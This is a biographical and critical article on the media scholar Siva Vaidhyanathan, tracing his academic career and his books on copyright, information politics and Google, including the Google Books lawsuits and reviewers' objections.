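# Siva Vaidhyanathan: career, books and public writing

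## From Texas newspapers to the University of Virginia

Siva Vaidhyanathan (born 1966) is an American cultural historian and media scholar. He is the Robertson Professor of Media Studies at the University of Virginia, in Charlottesville, and directs its Center for Media and Citizenship. He writes for readers who are neither lawyers nor engineers about how law and private companies shape what people can copy, read and find out. He first became known for *Copyrights and Copywrongs* (2001), a history of American copyright. He has since written critical books on Google (2011) and Facebook (2018), along with many columns for newspapers and magazines. According to his University of Virginia faculty page, he is writing a three-volume study of the consequences of artificial intelligence.

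Copyright and fair use are central to the first half of Vaidhyanathan's career. Copyright is the right to control the copying and adaptation of a creative work for a limited time. It covers an author's expression, but not the underlying facts or ideas. Fair use is the rule in US law that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. In *Copyright as Cudgel*, an essay for *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, Vaidhyanathan (2002) explains that fair use is essentially a defense. Someone accused of infringement argues that the use was fair, pointing to the kind of work it draws on, its purpose (such as teaching, research or commentary), how little it takes, and how little it hurts the market for the original. For example, a critic who quotes a few lines of a book in a hostile review relies on fair use.

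### Reporter and doctoral student

Vaidhyanathan worked as a journalist for several Texas daily newspapers from 1988 to 1993. He then earned a BA in history in 1994 and a doctorate in American Studies in 1999, both from the University of Texas at Austin. His dissertation was titled "Unoriginal Sins: Copyright and American Culture," according to the department's list, *Dissertations*. The literary scholar Shelley Fisher Fishkin supervised it, and two years later it became the book *Copyrights and Copywrongs*.

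American Studies examines the culture of the United States using methods from history, literary criticism and other fields, and its topics vary widely. Within three years of Vaidhyanathan's degree, other students in the Texas department finished dissertations on the wedding business, on LSD and changing ideas of mental illness, and on cohousing. Fishkin's other students wrote about Mark Twain's reception in Japan and about technology and Black culture between the world wars. Vaidhyanathan's first book also deals at length with Twain and Black music.

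In *American Studies, Cultural History, and the Critique of Culture*, Rich Lowry notes that historians have had reservations for several decades about the field's embrace of theory and jargon. By Lowry's account, scholars on both sides are committed to studying culture but disagree about how to understand historical agency and subjectivity, roughly who acts in history and how people come to see themselves. Vaidhyanathan shares some of the historians' impatience. In the *Chronicle* essay, he wished that humanities scholars would step back from the "problematizing" and "theorizing" of their seminar rooms and organize around clear concerns, including copyright.

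Legal scholars who write on copyright work mostly from statutes and court decisions and ask what the law requires or ought to require, while someone trained in American Studies is more likely to start with songs, films and books and ask how the law affected them. Vaidhyanathan started with songs. In *Siva Vaidhyanathan On Copyrights and Wrongs*, a 2002 interview with Jason Haas for the technology site Slashdot, he traced the idea for his first book to rap. In the early 1990s, while others argued about the lyrics, he noticed that the samples (fragments of older recordings that producers layer into a new track) were getting thinner and more predictable. He had heard of copyright disputes in 1990 and 1991, and he suspected that lawsuits had scared musicians away from the more playful kinds of sampling. That led him to the history of American copyright, from nineteenth-century publishing through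 film and television to digital media.

He told Haas that the suspicion had proved right. The evidence he gave there was what he had heard as a fan and a coincidence of dates, which is enough to justify starting a research project but not to establish its conclusion. But a lawyer would probably have started from the court rulings and might never have asked how the records sounded before and after them.

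Vaidhyanathan presented himself as an outsider to copyright law. In May 2000 the US Copyright Office held a hearing at Stanford University on which uses to exempt from a new federal ban on breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. In *Testimony of Siva Vaidhyanathan* (2000) he told the officials, "I am not a lawyer or law professor," and introduced himself instead as a user, a reader, a teacher, a researcher and a citizen. Few scholars in his own discipline joined him at first. He reported in 2002 that fewer than a dozen people had come to a session he organized at the 2001 meeting of the American Studies Association on how the regulation of intellectual property threatens intellectual freedom.

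### New York, Madison, and New York again

He taught at New York University both before and after teaching at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Sources disagree on which university came first, but dated evidence establishes this order.

At the Stanford hearing in May 2000, he gave his address as the Department of Culture and Communication at NYU. In May 2002, Haas wrote that he had spent the past year as an assistant professor in Wisconsin's School of Library and Information Studies and would move to NYU in the fall. The author's note under the *Chronicle* essay, dated August 2, 2002, lists the same two posts in the same order. The Wisconsin job therefore lasted for about the academic year 2001–02, between two periods at NYU, and a biography that mentions only one move between the universities is incomplete. Some of the confusion comes from outdated information. In *Copyrights and Copywrongs*,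 a review of the paperback edition, Tim Brooks (2004) still placed him at Wisconsin in November 2004, perhaps because Brooks relied on an old author's note.

By then Vaidhyanathan had long been back in New York. In *The state of copyright activism*, an essay he wrote after a Supreme Court ruling of January 2003, he imagines his NYU classroom thirty-five years on. He wants to show his students *Casablanca*, as he does every semester. The library has a tape but no machine to play it, and the only other source is a stream from a media conglomerate. When he enters his "educator's code", nothing happens, so he does a Humphrey Bogart impression instead. He uses the joke to show that a digital lock can stop a teacher from showing a film even when the teacher could argue fair use.

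A library school was a reasonable place for a copyright critic to work. Vaidhyanathan told Haas that librarians had been at the forefront of opposition to the 1998 law protecting those digital locks, when very few other groups were paying attention.

He rose from assistant to associate professor at NYU. Around the time of his second book, in 2004, he ran the undergraduate program in communication studies, according to the radio program Focus 580's *Copyright, Intellectual Property and Fair Use*.

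The dates of Vaidhyanathan's other teaching jobs are harder to establish. In the fall of 2007, *Siva Vaidhyanathan*, the biography page of his blog about Google, named Wesleyan University and Columbia University along with Wisconsin and NYU, but gave no dates. Wesleyan is listed first on that page and in later versions, which suggests that he taught there first but does not prove it. The Virginia faculty page adds McMaster University, in Canada, and the University of Amsterdam.

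### The move to Virginia

Vaidhyanathan joined the University of Virginia in the fall of 2007. Media studies had begun there in 2000 as an interdisciplinary major and could appoint faculty only jointly with other departments. In the summer of 2007, it became a department that could hire on its own. Vaidhyanathan was the only new hire named in the university's August 31 report of the change (University of Virginia, 2007), and the university had been trying to recruit him for more than a year. The small department did not yet cover new media technology or media policy, among other areas.

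His title was associate professor of media studies and law, and his first courses were to be on copyright law and on new technology. Seven years earlier he had told the Copyright Office that he was not a law professor, and his biographies list no law degree. He did teach in the law school. Open to Debate's *Siva Vaidhyanathan*, a speaker's biography from 2011 or later, says he taught there as well as in media studies, and he mentioned it himself after about a decade at Virginia. His present faculty page lists no law courses, only the introductory lecture course in media studies and two graduate courses, one in media theory and one in how to teach the subject.

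He had become Robertson Professor by January 2016. He also chaired the department for a time, but the dates are unclear. An undated note in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls him chair and mentions his 2011 book on Google. The department announced Camilla Fojas as its new chair from August 1, 2018, so his term must have ended by then and may have ended well before.

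In *Siva Vaidhyanathan*, a statement for the university's general-education program, Vaidhyanathan writes that he could not work on copyright, privacy or the way people discover information from within one discipline. He names eleven that he draws on, from economics and law to music and statistics, and says he teaches the same way. He rejects the idea that small liberal arts colleges educate students better than large public research universities, because he believes only the large universities offer such a range of resources and conversations. He gives no evidence for the comparison, and some readers at Wesleyan, where he once taught, would presumably disagree. He has held this conviction in public, though, and had a prominent part in *Starving the Beast* (2016), a documentary about higher education.

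Outside the university, he is a fellow of the New York Institute for the Humanities and has been a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society. He was also a fellow of the Institute for the Future of the Book, which hosted his blog in the 2000s. From 2012 through 2018 he sat on the board of the Digital Public Library of America, a nonprofit that gives the public access through one website to the digitized collections of American libraries, archives and museums. He had spent a decade arguing that copyright was closing off shared culture, and the board seat let him help run an institution that was opening up access to it.

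### The Center for Media and Citizenship

The center opened in January 2016 with Vaidhyanathan as founding executive director. The idea came from two alumni, the media lawyer Richard Marks and the NBCUniversal executive Edward Swindler, who had worked as students at WUVA, a campus radio station. They obtained a grant from the Jefferson Trust to develop their plan. Marks told UVA Magazine, in *New center examines connections between media and citizenship* (2016), that they had first worried about WUVA, which trained students for a kind of commercial broadcasting that digital technology was overtaking. In The Cavalier Daily's *U.Va. opens center to examine relationship between media, citizenship* (2016), Vaidhyanathan began his account with the collapse of many newspapers. He said the two alumni came to him with their concern about journalism, and he proposed a center that would begin with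 the needs of citizens in a democratic republic.

Vaidhyanathan's center at the University of Virginia is not a journalism school. The university has never had a journalism school, department or major, and he did not want to start one. When the university announced the center, he argued that a broad liberal arts education was the best training for a journalist, and he left the question of how to rescue the traditional press to the schools already working on it. He wanted to ask what sources of information citizens should have, how they can tell which ones to believe, and where they can talk to one another. He told the student paper that the center would concentrate on the media around Charlottesville for its first couple of years.

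The Center for Media and Citizenship's early output was very local. Coy Barefoot, a Charlottesville journalist who became the center's producer and editor, hosted a weekly television program on two nearby stations, with Vaidhyanathan as co-executive producer. The first guest was the governor of Virginia, and the city's police chief and the university's president were due to follow. Barefoot also presented a weekly radio hour and podcast with the university's station, WTJU. The center planned an archive of filmed interviews with veteran journalists, and internships in which students would do the filming and editing.

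Much of Vaidhyanathan's work for the center was teaching. His courses included seminars on privacy and surveillance, on copyright, and on sports and the media, and a January course that takes students to media companies in Manhattan. About twenty years after leaving newspapers, he also taught "Reporting Crime and Punishment," in which students interviewed people who work in the criminal justice system and wrote and filmed their own stories.

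The center's work has since shifted. The University of Virginia's current faculty page doesn't mention the center's television program, but it lists a Democracy Lab, several podcasts and the *Virginia Quarterly Review*, a literary magazine that the university has published since 1925. The page's wording suggests that the center produces the magazine. In 2016 the center claimed only a "close affiliation" with it, which is the safer description.

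The Democracy Lab is probably the Deliberative Media Lab, though this is a guess from the names. C-VILLE Weekly's *Democracy dialogues*, an article on the university's plans for a new democracy institute, calls Vaidhyanathan the director of that lab and places it within the university's wider Democracy Initiative.

He co-hosts "Democracy in Danger," the podcast he is most closely tied to. According to the Karsh Institute of Democracy's *Siva Vaidhyanathan*, the show belongs to that institute, another part of the university, so the center may not count it among its own podcasts. The show covers subjects well beyond elections. In one episode, recorded before a live audience at a Charlottesville film studio, the hosts discussed fifty years of feminism in print and on film with a guest from the feminist magazine *Ms.* and a scholar of South Asian and Middle Eastern cinema.

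## The books on copyright

In *Copyrights and Copywrongs* (2001), Vaidhyanathan argues that American copyright began as a limited bargain between authors and the public, and that lawmakers, courts and media companies have since turned it into something close to private property. He thinks this change makes new work harder to produce, especially for people who are not yet established. He does not want to abolish copyright. In his essay on copyright activism, he calls copyright "a good deal for everyone" when the law considers all interests, and warns other critics against talk of the "end of copyright."

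The US Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights for "limited times" in order to promote the progress of science, which then meant learning in general. Authors and publishers get a temporary monopoly, and the public gets the work and eventually the freedom to copy it. Vaidhyanathan lists four safeguards that kept this monopoly from working as censorship. The first two are fair use and the freedom to reuse facts and ideas. The third is the "first sale" rule, under which the buyer of a book may lend or resell it, as libraries do. The fourth is that copyright expires. He says this expiry is why bookstores stock cheap scholarly editions of *Huckleberry Finn*, while Ralph Ellison's *Invisible Man* has no annotated edition.

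Vaidhyanathan calls copyright "thin" when it leaves later authors plenty of room to build on earlier work, and "thick" when it gives owners more control over how others use their work. Europe has tended toward thick protection. As Brooks summarizes the argument, media conglomerates lobby for thick rules at international treaty conferences, then tell Congress that US law must conform to them.

### From Mark Twain to Hollywood

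Vaidhyanathan starts his history in England, where copyright served censors and publishers before it served authors. In 1557 Queen Mary chartered the Stationers' Company, whose members divided up the right to print particular books. They lost their monopoly when the licensing acts lapsed in 1694. They then asked Parliament to protect authors instead. The resulting Statute of Anne (1710) did so, but a writer still had to sell the rights to a publisher to earn anything. The law professor Niels Schaumann reviews this book and one by the legal scholar Jessica Litman at length in *Copyright Class War* (2004). He adds that the recording industry still uses the Stationers' tactic, presenting its lawsuits as a defense of artists.

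The central figure in the United States is Mark Twain. In December 1906 he told a congressional committee that copyright should last forever and should cover ideas as well as their expression. Congress mostly ignored him in the Copyright Act of 1909, but Vaidhyanathan thinks the law has since moved toward what Twain wanted.

Twain had favored thin copyright when he was younger. Vaidhyanathan explains the change partly by Twain's keen sense of the difference between piracy (infringing a copyright) and plagiarism (using someone's ideas without credit), and partly by self-interest late in life. Schaumann finds neither explanation convincing, since the young Twain could have grasped the distinction too and was presumably no less selfish. He suggests that Twain's view changed as he acquired valuable copyrights, because writers who own few of them need other people's work as raw material, while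 those who own many want to guard them. Schaumann's explanation is simpler, and it helps Vaidhyanathan's case, because the same pattern recurs in his chapters on film and music.

One example is the director D. W. Griffith, who made a short film from Twain's story "The Death Disk" without permission in 1909. Vaidhyanathan testified to the Copyright Office in 2000 that Twain had himself taken the story from Thomas Carlyle. Brooks notes that Griffith later wanted everything he created protected. The studios likewise wanted to adapt novels freely while they were poor, and sued others once they were rich. Griffith's example shows that unauthorized borrowing can lead to important work, but not whether he could have bought the rights.

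Vaidhyanathan objects most to a test that courts adopted in the 1970s, under which a work can infringe by copying the "total concept and feel" of another. Judges applied it to greeting cards and then to television characters. The test weakens the rule that ideas are free to use, because a "feel" is much closer to an idea than to particular words or pictures.

### Blues, rap and the sampling lawsuits

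Schaumann thinks the chapter on music best supports the book's thesis. Blues musicians drew on a common stock of lyrics, melodies and chord patterns, and much of the creativity lay in the performance, so two singers could produce very different music from the same twelve bars. Copyright suits this tradition badly because it rewards whoever can claim a fixed composition. The publisher's description of the book goes further, calling this a bias against African-based cultures, in which borrowing is a tribute rather than a trespass.

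Rap producers brought the habit of borrowing into the recording studio, and they often changed their samples until listeners could not recognize the source. Many did not ask permission, and the owners of the sampled music began to sue. Vaidhyanathan cites a dispute that the group De La Soul settled by paying two former members of the Turtles, a 1960s pop group, about $1.7 million. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the sample was legal.

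In *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records* (1991), a federal court in New York ruled against the rapper Biz Markie, who had used about twenty seconds of piano chords from "Alone Again (Naturally)," a 1972 ballad by Gilbert O'Sullivan. According to Brooks, O'Sullivan suffered no economic harm, but he insisted on control over his recording and did not want it in any rap song. The judge began his opinion with the commandment "Thou shalt not steal" and did not consider whether the use might have been fair.

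Vaidhyanathan infers that rulings and settlements like these changed the music. Once record companies insisted on a license for every sample, a track built from many fragments needed many permissions, and any one owner could refuse or demand a high fee. This would explain the change he had noticed as a fan.

The legal part of this inference is sound. Brooks overstates the effect of the O'Sullivan case in writing that it "effectively shut down" sampling in rap, because Schaumann, writing in the same year, describes sampling as commonplace but licensed. Schaumann says that rappers typically sample without permission until a record company signs them, and then they need licenses. The musical part is harder to prove, since tastes and equipment were changing too. Counting samples per track before and after 1991 would test it.

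Courts did not always side with copyright owners. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), which Vaidhyanathan cited to the Copyright Office as a defense of users' rights, the Supreme Court held that a commercial parody by the rap group 2 Live Crew could be fair use. But most samples, unlike parodies, don't comment on the songs they copy.

Schaumann's sharpest objection to the music chapter concerns Led Zeppelin. The band credited the blues composer Willie Dixon for two songs on its first album but not for "Whole Lotta Love" on its second. Dixon sued in 1985 and received an undisclosed settlement in 1987. Vaidhyanathan disapproves of the suit, arguing that Dixon's song and Led Zeppelin's both draw on the common blues tradition and have completely different "feels." But nine pages earlier he attacks Hollywood for basing infringement claims on feel. Schaumann asks why feel should count as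 a defense if it is too vague to prove copying.

Vaidhyanathan could answer by dropping the word. If the shared lyrics came from the common stock, Dixon did not own them, and the feel of the two records doesn't matter. That reply fits the rest of the book, but it needs evidence that the lines were older than Dixon's song, and "the deep well of the blues tradition" is not evidence of that. Vaidhyanathan also does not simply side with poor musicians against rich ones. He describes the conflict as between established parties in the music business and those trying to get established, and here he defended a famous band against an older Black songwriter.

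### The objection to "intellectual property"

The commandment in the O'Sullivan ruling is an example of what Vaidhyanathan calls "property talk." In an October 2001 talk at Stanford, according to Elizabeth Rader's notice of it, he proposed dropping the phrase "intellectual property" and discussing copyright, patents and trademarks separately, as matters of policy. His reason is tactical as well as legal, since he thinks anyone who accepts that a song is property like a car has already lost the argument over fair use. The owner can call the use theft and, as he puts it, "You can't argue for theft."

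Schaumann's legal history supports Vaidhyanathan. In 1774 the House of Lords rejected the idea that English authors had a permanent natural right in their published work. In *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834), the US Supreme Court based American copyright on the Constitution and acts of Congress. If Congress creates copyright to serve the public, it may also limit copyright for the same reason.

Vaidhyanathan objects to calling copyright "property" because most people think of property as something natural and exclusive that comes before any policy choice, and he says the word brings this assumption into debates about copyright. He concedes that copyright is technically property, since the state defines ownership of land too, and people buy, sell and inherit copyrights as they do houses. He is probably right about the word's effect, but media companies would still lobby on copyright if everyone stopped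 using it.

### Napster and digital locks

The last full chapter of *Copyrights and Copywrongs* is about the internet. Napster, a service that let people copy music from one another's computers, had 77 million registered users at one point. A computer has to copy a file to display or play it, so a law that regulates copying can now regulate reading and listening.

Vaidhyanathan describes four "surrenders" in the official response. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law that protects digital locks, replaced a balance of interests with control by owners. Private interests displaced the public interest. International bodies such as the World Trade Organization took decisions away from elected legislatures. Culture gave way to technology, because digital locks block uses that a loosely enforced law would allow.

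Schaumann thinks Vaidhyanathan is often out of his depth here. He singles out the claim that turning Mozart's *Jupiter* Symphony into ones and zeros has "collapsed" the distinction between ideas and expression. A digital recording is no more an idea than the groove in a vinyl record, and courts had settled some twenty years earlier that copyright can protect computer code. The criticism is correct, but Schaumann's own article contains a better version of Vaidhyanathan's argument, in which the danger to free ideas comes from digital locks, whatever the work's format. An encyclopedia combines facts, which nobody owns, with copyrighted sentences. If a digital lock covers the whole work and the law forbids breaking it even to reach the facts, the publisher controls both.

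Vaidhyanathan had made this case at the Stanford hearing in May 2000. He asked the Librarian of Congress, who could grant exemptions from the ban on breaking locks, to exempt works that were not easily available in an unlocked format, and not to apply the ban to facts, government documents or anything else outside copyright. He also criticized the scheme because the Librarian could permit people to break a lock but could not permit anyone to sell them the tools. He compared this to allowing people to record television while banning video recorders.

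A lawyer for Time Warner had testified that media companies could not prosper by keeping their works from the public. Vaidhyanathan answered with the ordinary economic argument that a company with a monopoly on a popular old film gains by limiting free showings, because scarcity keeps the price up. His further claim, that companies would shut out hostile critics, was more of a guess.

The transcript of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Hearing on Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2000) opens with a warning from Marybeth Peters, the head of the office, that speculation and conjecture would not be enough proof. Vaidhyanathan, the first witness, then called his own fears "speculative and alarmist." That October the Librarian of Congress exempted only two narrow classes of works, neither of which covered films: lists of websites blocked by filtering software,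 and written works and software whose locks had broken or become obsolete.

Vaidhyanathan feared that copyright owners would use the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against research and criticism, and within a few years he could cite cases that bore this out. In 2001 the recording industry's trade association used the act to threaten the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten over a paper on the industry's encryption. In 2002 the Church of Scientology used another part of the act, which lets copyright owners demand the removal of material, to make Google block links to a Norwegian site that criticized the church. However, a jury acquitted Elcomsoft, a Russian company prosecuted for selling a program to copy e-books.

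### *The Anarchist in the Library*

Vaidhyanathan planned his next book as a sequel about digital entertainment. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, he widened it to cover what he called "information politics." *The Anarchist in the Library* (2004) describes a conflict between information anarchy, in which anyone can pass anything to anyone, and information oligarchy, in which governments and large companies decide what circulates. Its model for anarchy is the peer-to-peer network, which lets users copy files directly from one another's computers.

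Before the book was published, he set out its argument in *The new information ecosystem*, a series for the website openDemocracy. His examples go beyond music. A Chinese dissident spread political messages by attaching them to locusts. Federal agents pressed American librarians for information about their patrons after two of the September 11 hijackers had used computers at a public library in Arlington, Virginia. Some Canadian women reportedly lost access to a test for breast cancer risk because an American company had patented the genes and charged too much.

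Vaidhyanathan thinks anarchy and oligarchy strengthen each other. File sharing frightens governments and companies into tighter controls, and the controls drive hackers to build networks that are harder to police. He rejects oligarchy because the measures that stop people from trading songs also stop dissidents from organizing. He rejects anarchy because people on anonymous networks don't have to answer for what they do, including trading child pornography, and because anarchists tear down controls without building institutions. In openDemocracy's *Cyberspace, copyright and cynicism*, he compares activists who expect technology to do their work to the Cynics of ancient Greece, who wanted to be citizens of the universe but never built a universal city.

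His position therefore depends on the country. Under a dictatorship, he supports encrypted and anonymous networks as essential tools. In a country with a healthy public sphere, he thinks people should weigh the harms of anarchy and correct its excesses through open debate. Boing Boing's enthusiastic review, *Anarchist in the Library* (2004), picks out this preference for deliberation as the best part of the book: courts and legislatures should set the limits of copyright, rather than the engineers who design digital locks. Vaidhyanathan's model institution is the public library, which is noncommercial and open to everyone but still has rules.

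Vaidhyanathan also recounts an argument with Randy Cohen of *The New York Times*, who told him that digital music "democratize[s] the ability to rip off an artist" and that file sharers wanted praise for it as well. "He got me," Vaidhyanathan writes. Cohen thought of copyright as belonging to artists, while Vaidhyanathan had been thinking mainly of corporations. Both can have a stake in the same song, and a case against record companies does not by itself justify taking the singer's work for free.

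Tom Slee (2008) recommended the book on his website but found another gap. Vaidhyanathan had told a journalist that African musicians could do without record companies because they could make and distribute a record for under $10,000. Slee replied that companies also promote records, and that putting a song online does little good if nobody knows it exists. He also thought the book had dated quickly, because by 2008 people got their music from iTunes and met their friends on Facebook, both centrally controlled, and the book's index had no entry for Google. Vaidhyanathan commented under the review that Slee had identified the book's weaknesses "perfectly."

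Clifford Lynch (2005), reviewing the book for *College & Research Libraries*, was less forgiving. He had praised *Copyrights and Copywrongs* for insisting that cultural goals should shape the law, but he thought the new book covered too many subjects in too little depth. He also disliked the way Vaidhyanathan ridiculed opponents instead of answering them. One target was the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who predicted conflict between civilizations. Vaidhyanathan does argue against Huntington that cultures have always grown by mixing, so attempts to wall them off would leave them stagnant, but this does not answer Lynch's complaint about dismissing a large body of work in a phrase. Lynch also objected to a startling, unsourced claim that White House officials had considered redesigning the internet and licensing its use. He still thought the book worth reading and especially liked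 its conclusion.

### Critical Information Studies

By 2006 Vaidhyanathan was writing about law, software, libraries and global culture together, and he proposed the name "critical information studies" for research that also combined them. His essay *Afterword: Critical Information Studies*, written for the journal *Cultural Studies*, describes emerging research on how commerce, creativity and other human affairs regulate culture and information. The field's topics include copyright, electronic voting, encryption and the preservation of ancient traditions, and its contributors range from economists to ethnomusicologists. According to a passage quoted on the French blog Affordance, he chose the name "almost by default" by joining critical theory, which examines power in society, to information theory, the mathematical study of communication.

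Much of the older research on free expression is about whether people have the right to speak or publish. Vaidhyanathan wants researchers to also study who can get access to information, what it costs, and who keeps quiet for fear of the consequences. For instance, a teacher may have the right to discuss a film in class but be unable to afford the license to show it.

The central idea is "semiotic democracy," citizens' ability to use the signs and symbols around them as they choose. Brooks illustrates it with two political advertisements from *Copyrights and Copywrongs*, both of which used references that almost every voter would recognize. Ron Kirk, a mayor of Dallas, ran one that called him captain of the "Dallas enterprise," and it went off the air after the owners of *Star Trek* threatened to sue. Ralph Nader parodied a MasterCard commercial in his 2000 presidential campaign, and MasterCard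 sued him and lost.

Cohen's objection already showed a weakness in this definition. A struggling musician's new song is also a sign, and other people may want to use it. If citizens alone determine how they use it, the musician has no say, and little remains of even thin copyright. Vaidhyanathan's other work implies a limit, since he wants to keep copyright, but the definition does not include one.

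He returned to the law in *Intellectual Property: A Very Short Introduction* (2017), a brief guide for general readers from Oxford University Press. Its title uses the phrase "intellectual property," which he had proposed discarding in 2001. The book covers the copyright questions of his earlier books as well as patents, which protect inventions, and trademarks, which protect the names and symbols that identify a seller's goods.

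## The books on Google and Facebook

Vaidhyanathan was already writing a book about Google in 2008, when Tom Slee pointed out that his earlier book, *The Anarchist in the Library*, had no index entry for the company. In *The Googlization of Everything (And Why We Should Worry)* (2011), he argues that Google has gained great power over what people find and trust online, partly because public institutions were weak. *Antisocial Media* (2018) is harsher about Facebook, which he thinks connects people well enough but makes it harder for them to govern themselves.

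### Drafting a book in public

Vaidhyanathan drafted the Google book on a blog that went live on September 24, 2007 (Institute for the Future of the Book, *the googlization of everything*, 2007). In his first post, he promised to publish passages as he wrote them, for readers to "rip up or smooth over" (Vaidhyanathan, 2007). He complained that Google was a "black box" and said he would be a hypocrite to write about it in secret.

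One reader replied that the subtitle had already written him into a corner. Another predicted that he would finish the book alone in a quiet room, as he always had. A reader commenting on his 2007 outline, *Where is this book going*, told him that he had confused Google's revenue with its profit. He had copied the figure, $3 billion a year, from a 2005 essay, when it was roughly right for revenue. He also reused a sentence from that essay, changing the description of the damage Google had done to the world from "minimal" to "largely invisible."

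### Search and advertising

Google's original ranking method, PageRank, treats a link to a web page as a vote for it, and votes from heavily linked pages count for more. In a draft chapter, *The Googlization of Universities* (2009), Vaidhyanathan traces the idea to citation analysis, which measures academic work by how often other scholars cite it. This makes popularity a proxy for quality. He points out that scholars may cite an article often because they accept it or because they doubt it, and a citation count doesn't distinguish between the two.

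Google's own choices also shape its search results. In Publishers Weekly's *The Googlization of Books* (2011), Vaidhyanathan recalls that early search engines returned pornography for ordinary words such as "Asian," until Google learned to filter it. He thinks the filtering improved the web, but it also means that the results reflect more than users' judgments. In *Don't Be Evil*, his review of the book for The New Republic, Evgeny Morozov agrees that people write algorithms and can build their biases into them.

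It is less certain how much ranking changes what people know. The draft chapter cites two studies of which search tools students use, but neither result shows what the students learned. In the British research, 45 percent of students chose Google as their main search tool and 10 percent went first to the library catalogue. In the other, a 2007 study at a California college, only about one student in ten began with Google or Yahoo.

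Vaidhyanathan writes that "we are not Google's customers, we are its product." Google uses what it knows about people to decide which advertisements they see, and it charges the advertisers. He concedes that television networks have long sold their viewers' attention in much the same way, but Google collects far more about each person, and he thinks most users don't understand the exchange. Few users change their privacy settings, so Google's default settings matter more than the choices it offers.

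Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2011), a hostile piece from a pro-market website, calls this argument "utterly condescending" and says it treats people as sheep. Google's spending suggests he was right about defaults. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, and in August 2024 US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had used such contracts to maintain an illegal monopoly.

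The ruling also supplies an explanation missing from the book. In *Search and Destroy* (2011), a review for Bookforum, Charles Petersen complained that Vaidhyanathan called competition in search "almost impossible to imagine" but never systematically explained why. Mehta explained that default placement brings in more searches, which give Google more data for improving its results and more advertising money to pay for the next default. Petersen also wanted the book to discuss a shared index of the web that any search engine could use. In September 2025 Mehta took a limited step in that direction by ordering Google to share some of its index and user data with qualified competitors.

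### Public failure and techno-fundamentalism

Vaidhyanathan coined "public failure" as a counterpart to "market failure," economists' term for cases where markets serve people badly. In the draft chapter, he defines it as what happens when the state withdraws commitment and money from a public need and an ambitious firm takes over the service for its own advantage. In the finished book, as quoted in course notes from the CUNY Graduate Center, he adds that "public institutions are relieved of pressure to perform their tasks well." If a company is scanning the books, for example, a legislature has less reason to pay a library to do it.

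Techno-fundamentalism is the belief that people can always "invent something, to solve the problem that the last invention created," as Vaidhyanathan put it in a 2008 debate. This belief makes public failure easier to accept, since there seems little reason to repair an old institution if engineers will soon replace it.

The Technology Liberation Front review objects that governments fail for reasons of their own, such as "regulatory capture," in which an industry gains control of the officials meant to regulate it. Vaidhyanathan also has no good answer to the review's question about which public authority should have organized the web. The press critic Jack Shafer adds in *The Great God Google* (2011) that any company with a good, cheap service sets its own rules and crowds out alternatives.

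These objections are strong for web search, because Google did not take over a public search engine that had lost its funding. They are weaker for books, because research libraries owned the collections and had been scanning parts of them since the 1980s, so there was a public service for a company to take over. Petersen also found the chapter on books more persuasive, although he noted that books were peripheral to Google's business.

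### The library books

In December 2004 Google announced that it would scan books from five major libraries, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). The University of Michigan offered its whole collection of about 7.8 million works. Readers would see the full text of out-of-copyright books, but only short snippets of the rest. Google did not ask copyright owners for permission, though publishers could opt out. The Authors Guild and five publishers sued in 2005.

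Vaidhyanathan had spent years defending fair use, but unlike most critics of strong copyright, he did not side with Google. In *A Risky Gamble With Google* (2005), he says he is "thrilled and dazzled" by the idea of searching millions of books, which could turn up what card catalogs miss. For example, a researcher looking up the White House adviser Karl Rove would never learn from a catalog that a biography of the chess champion Bobby Fischer mentions him. But Vaidhyanathan wanted libraries to build the search tool themselves.

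His first objection was about privacy. He knew librarians who would rather go to jail than reveal what he had borrowed, and he doubted that Google's employees would do the same. He also thought libraries were handing a permanent duty to a company that might not exist in a hundred years.

His third objection was about copyright. Search engines copy every web page unless its owner opts out, but anyone copying a printed book normally has to ask first. Google was asking the courts to apply the web's custom to books. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), a federal appeals court in California had accepted a search engine's use of thumbnail copies of photographs as fair use, but Vaidhyanathan feared that a New York court would reject Google's argument. One had already ruled in 2000 against MP3.com, a company that copied CDs so that customers who owned them could listen online. A broad ruling against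 Google might endanger web search and frighten university lawyers into forbidding legal uses.

By 2011 Vaidhyanathan thought a Google victory would be dangerous too. He told Publishers Weekly that if the Supreme Court sided with Google, the big content companies would persuade Congress to restrict fair use. In *Google Books, Fair Uses, and "Copyright" as Misnomer*, Julian Sanchez (2011) was surprised to find him hostile to the fair-use defense.

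Google and its opponents tried to settle in 2008 for $125 million. Vaidhyanathan liked the settlement even less than the lawsuit. The deal would have given Google a near-monopoly on electronic copies of millions of out-of-print books, and it promised public libraries a free terminal that he called an "electronic book vending machine." He also objected that private parties were making national information policy through a lawsuit. Judge Denny Chin rejected the deal in March 2011. Vaidhyanathan told an audience at the Library of Congress (2011) that the rejection was "the perfect opportunity to look for a better way."

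The case went back to the question of fair use. Chin ruled for Google in November 2013, and the federal appeals court in New York agreed in October 2015. The judges reasoned that a search tool serves a different purpose from the books, and that the snippets are too small to replace them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016. Busse (2021) writes in a law journal that Google Books "stood unscathed."

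Vaidhyanathan's legal forecast was therefore wrong. The New York courts did not reject Google's fair use defense, and Congress did not restrict fair use in response to Google's victory. He was closer to right about the public interest. The rulings let people search books that are still in copyright but not read them, so most out-of-print books from the twentieth century still can't be read online. As a remedy, Busse proposes extended collective licensing, in which one organization grants licenses on behalf of a whole class of copyright owners, including those it cannot find.

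### The Human Knowledge Project

Vaidhyanathan's remedy was the Human Knowledge Project, a publicly funded global digital library that might take fifty years to build. It would use existing libraries as local centers and plan the laws, software, file formats and staff the system would need. He modeled it on the Human Genome Project. In a talk reported by American Libraries, he said the genome scientists had turned down a company's offer of a free database because the company wanted the right to profit from it, and had then produced their own just as quickly.

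The Michigan librarian Paul Courant defended the partnership with Google by arguing that libraries could never have scanned so many books so fast. Vaidhyanathan replied that it was a fallacy to assume nobody else would ever have done it, and that doing the job well mattered more than doing it fast. In a short statement for The New Atlantis, he concedes that people might discuss the project and decide it wasn't worth the cost.

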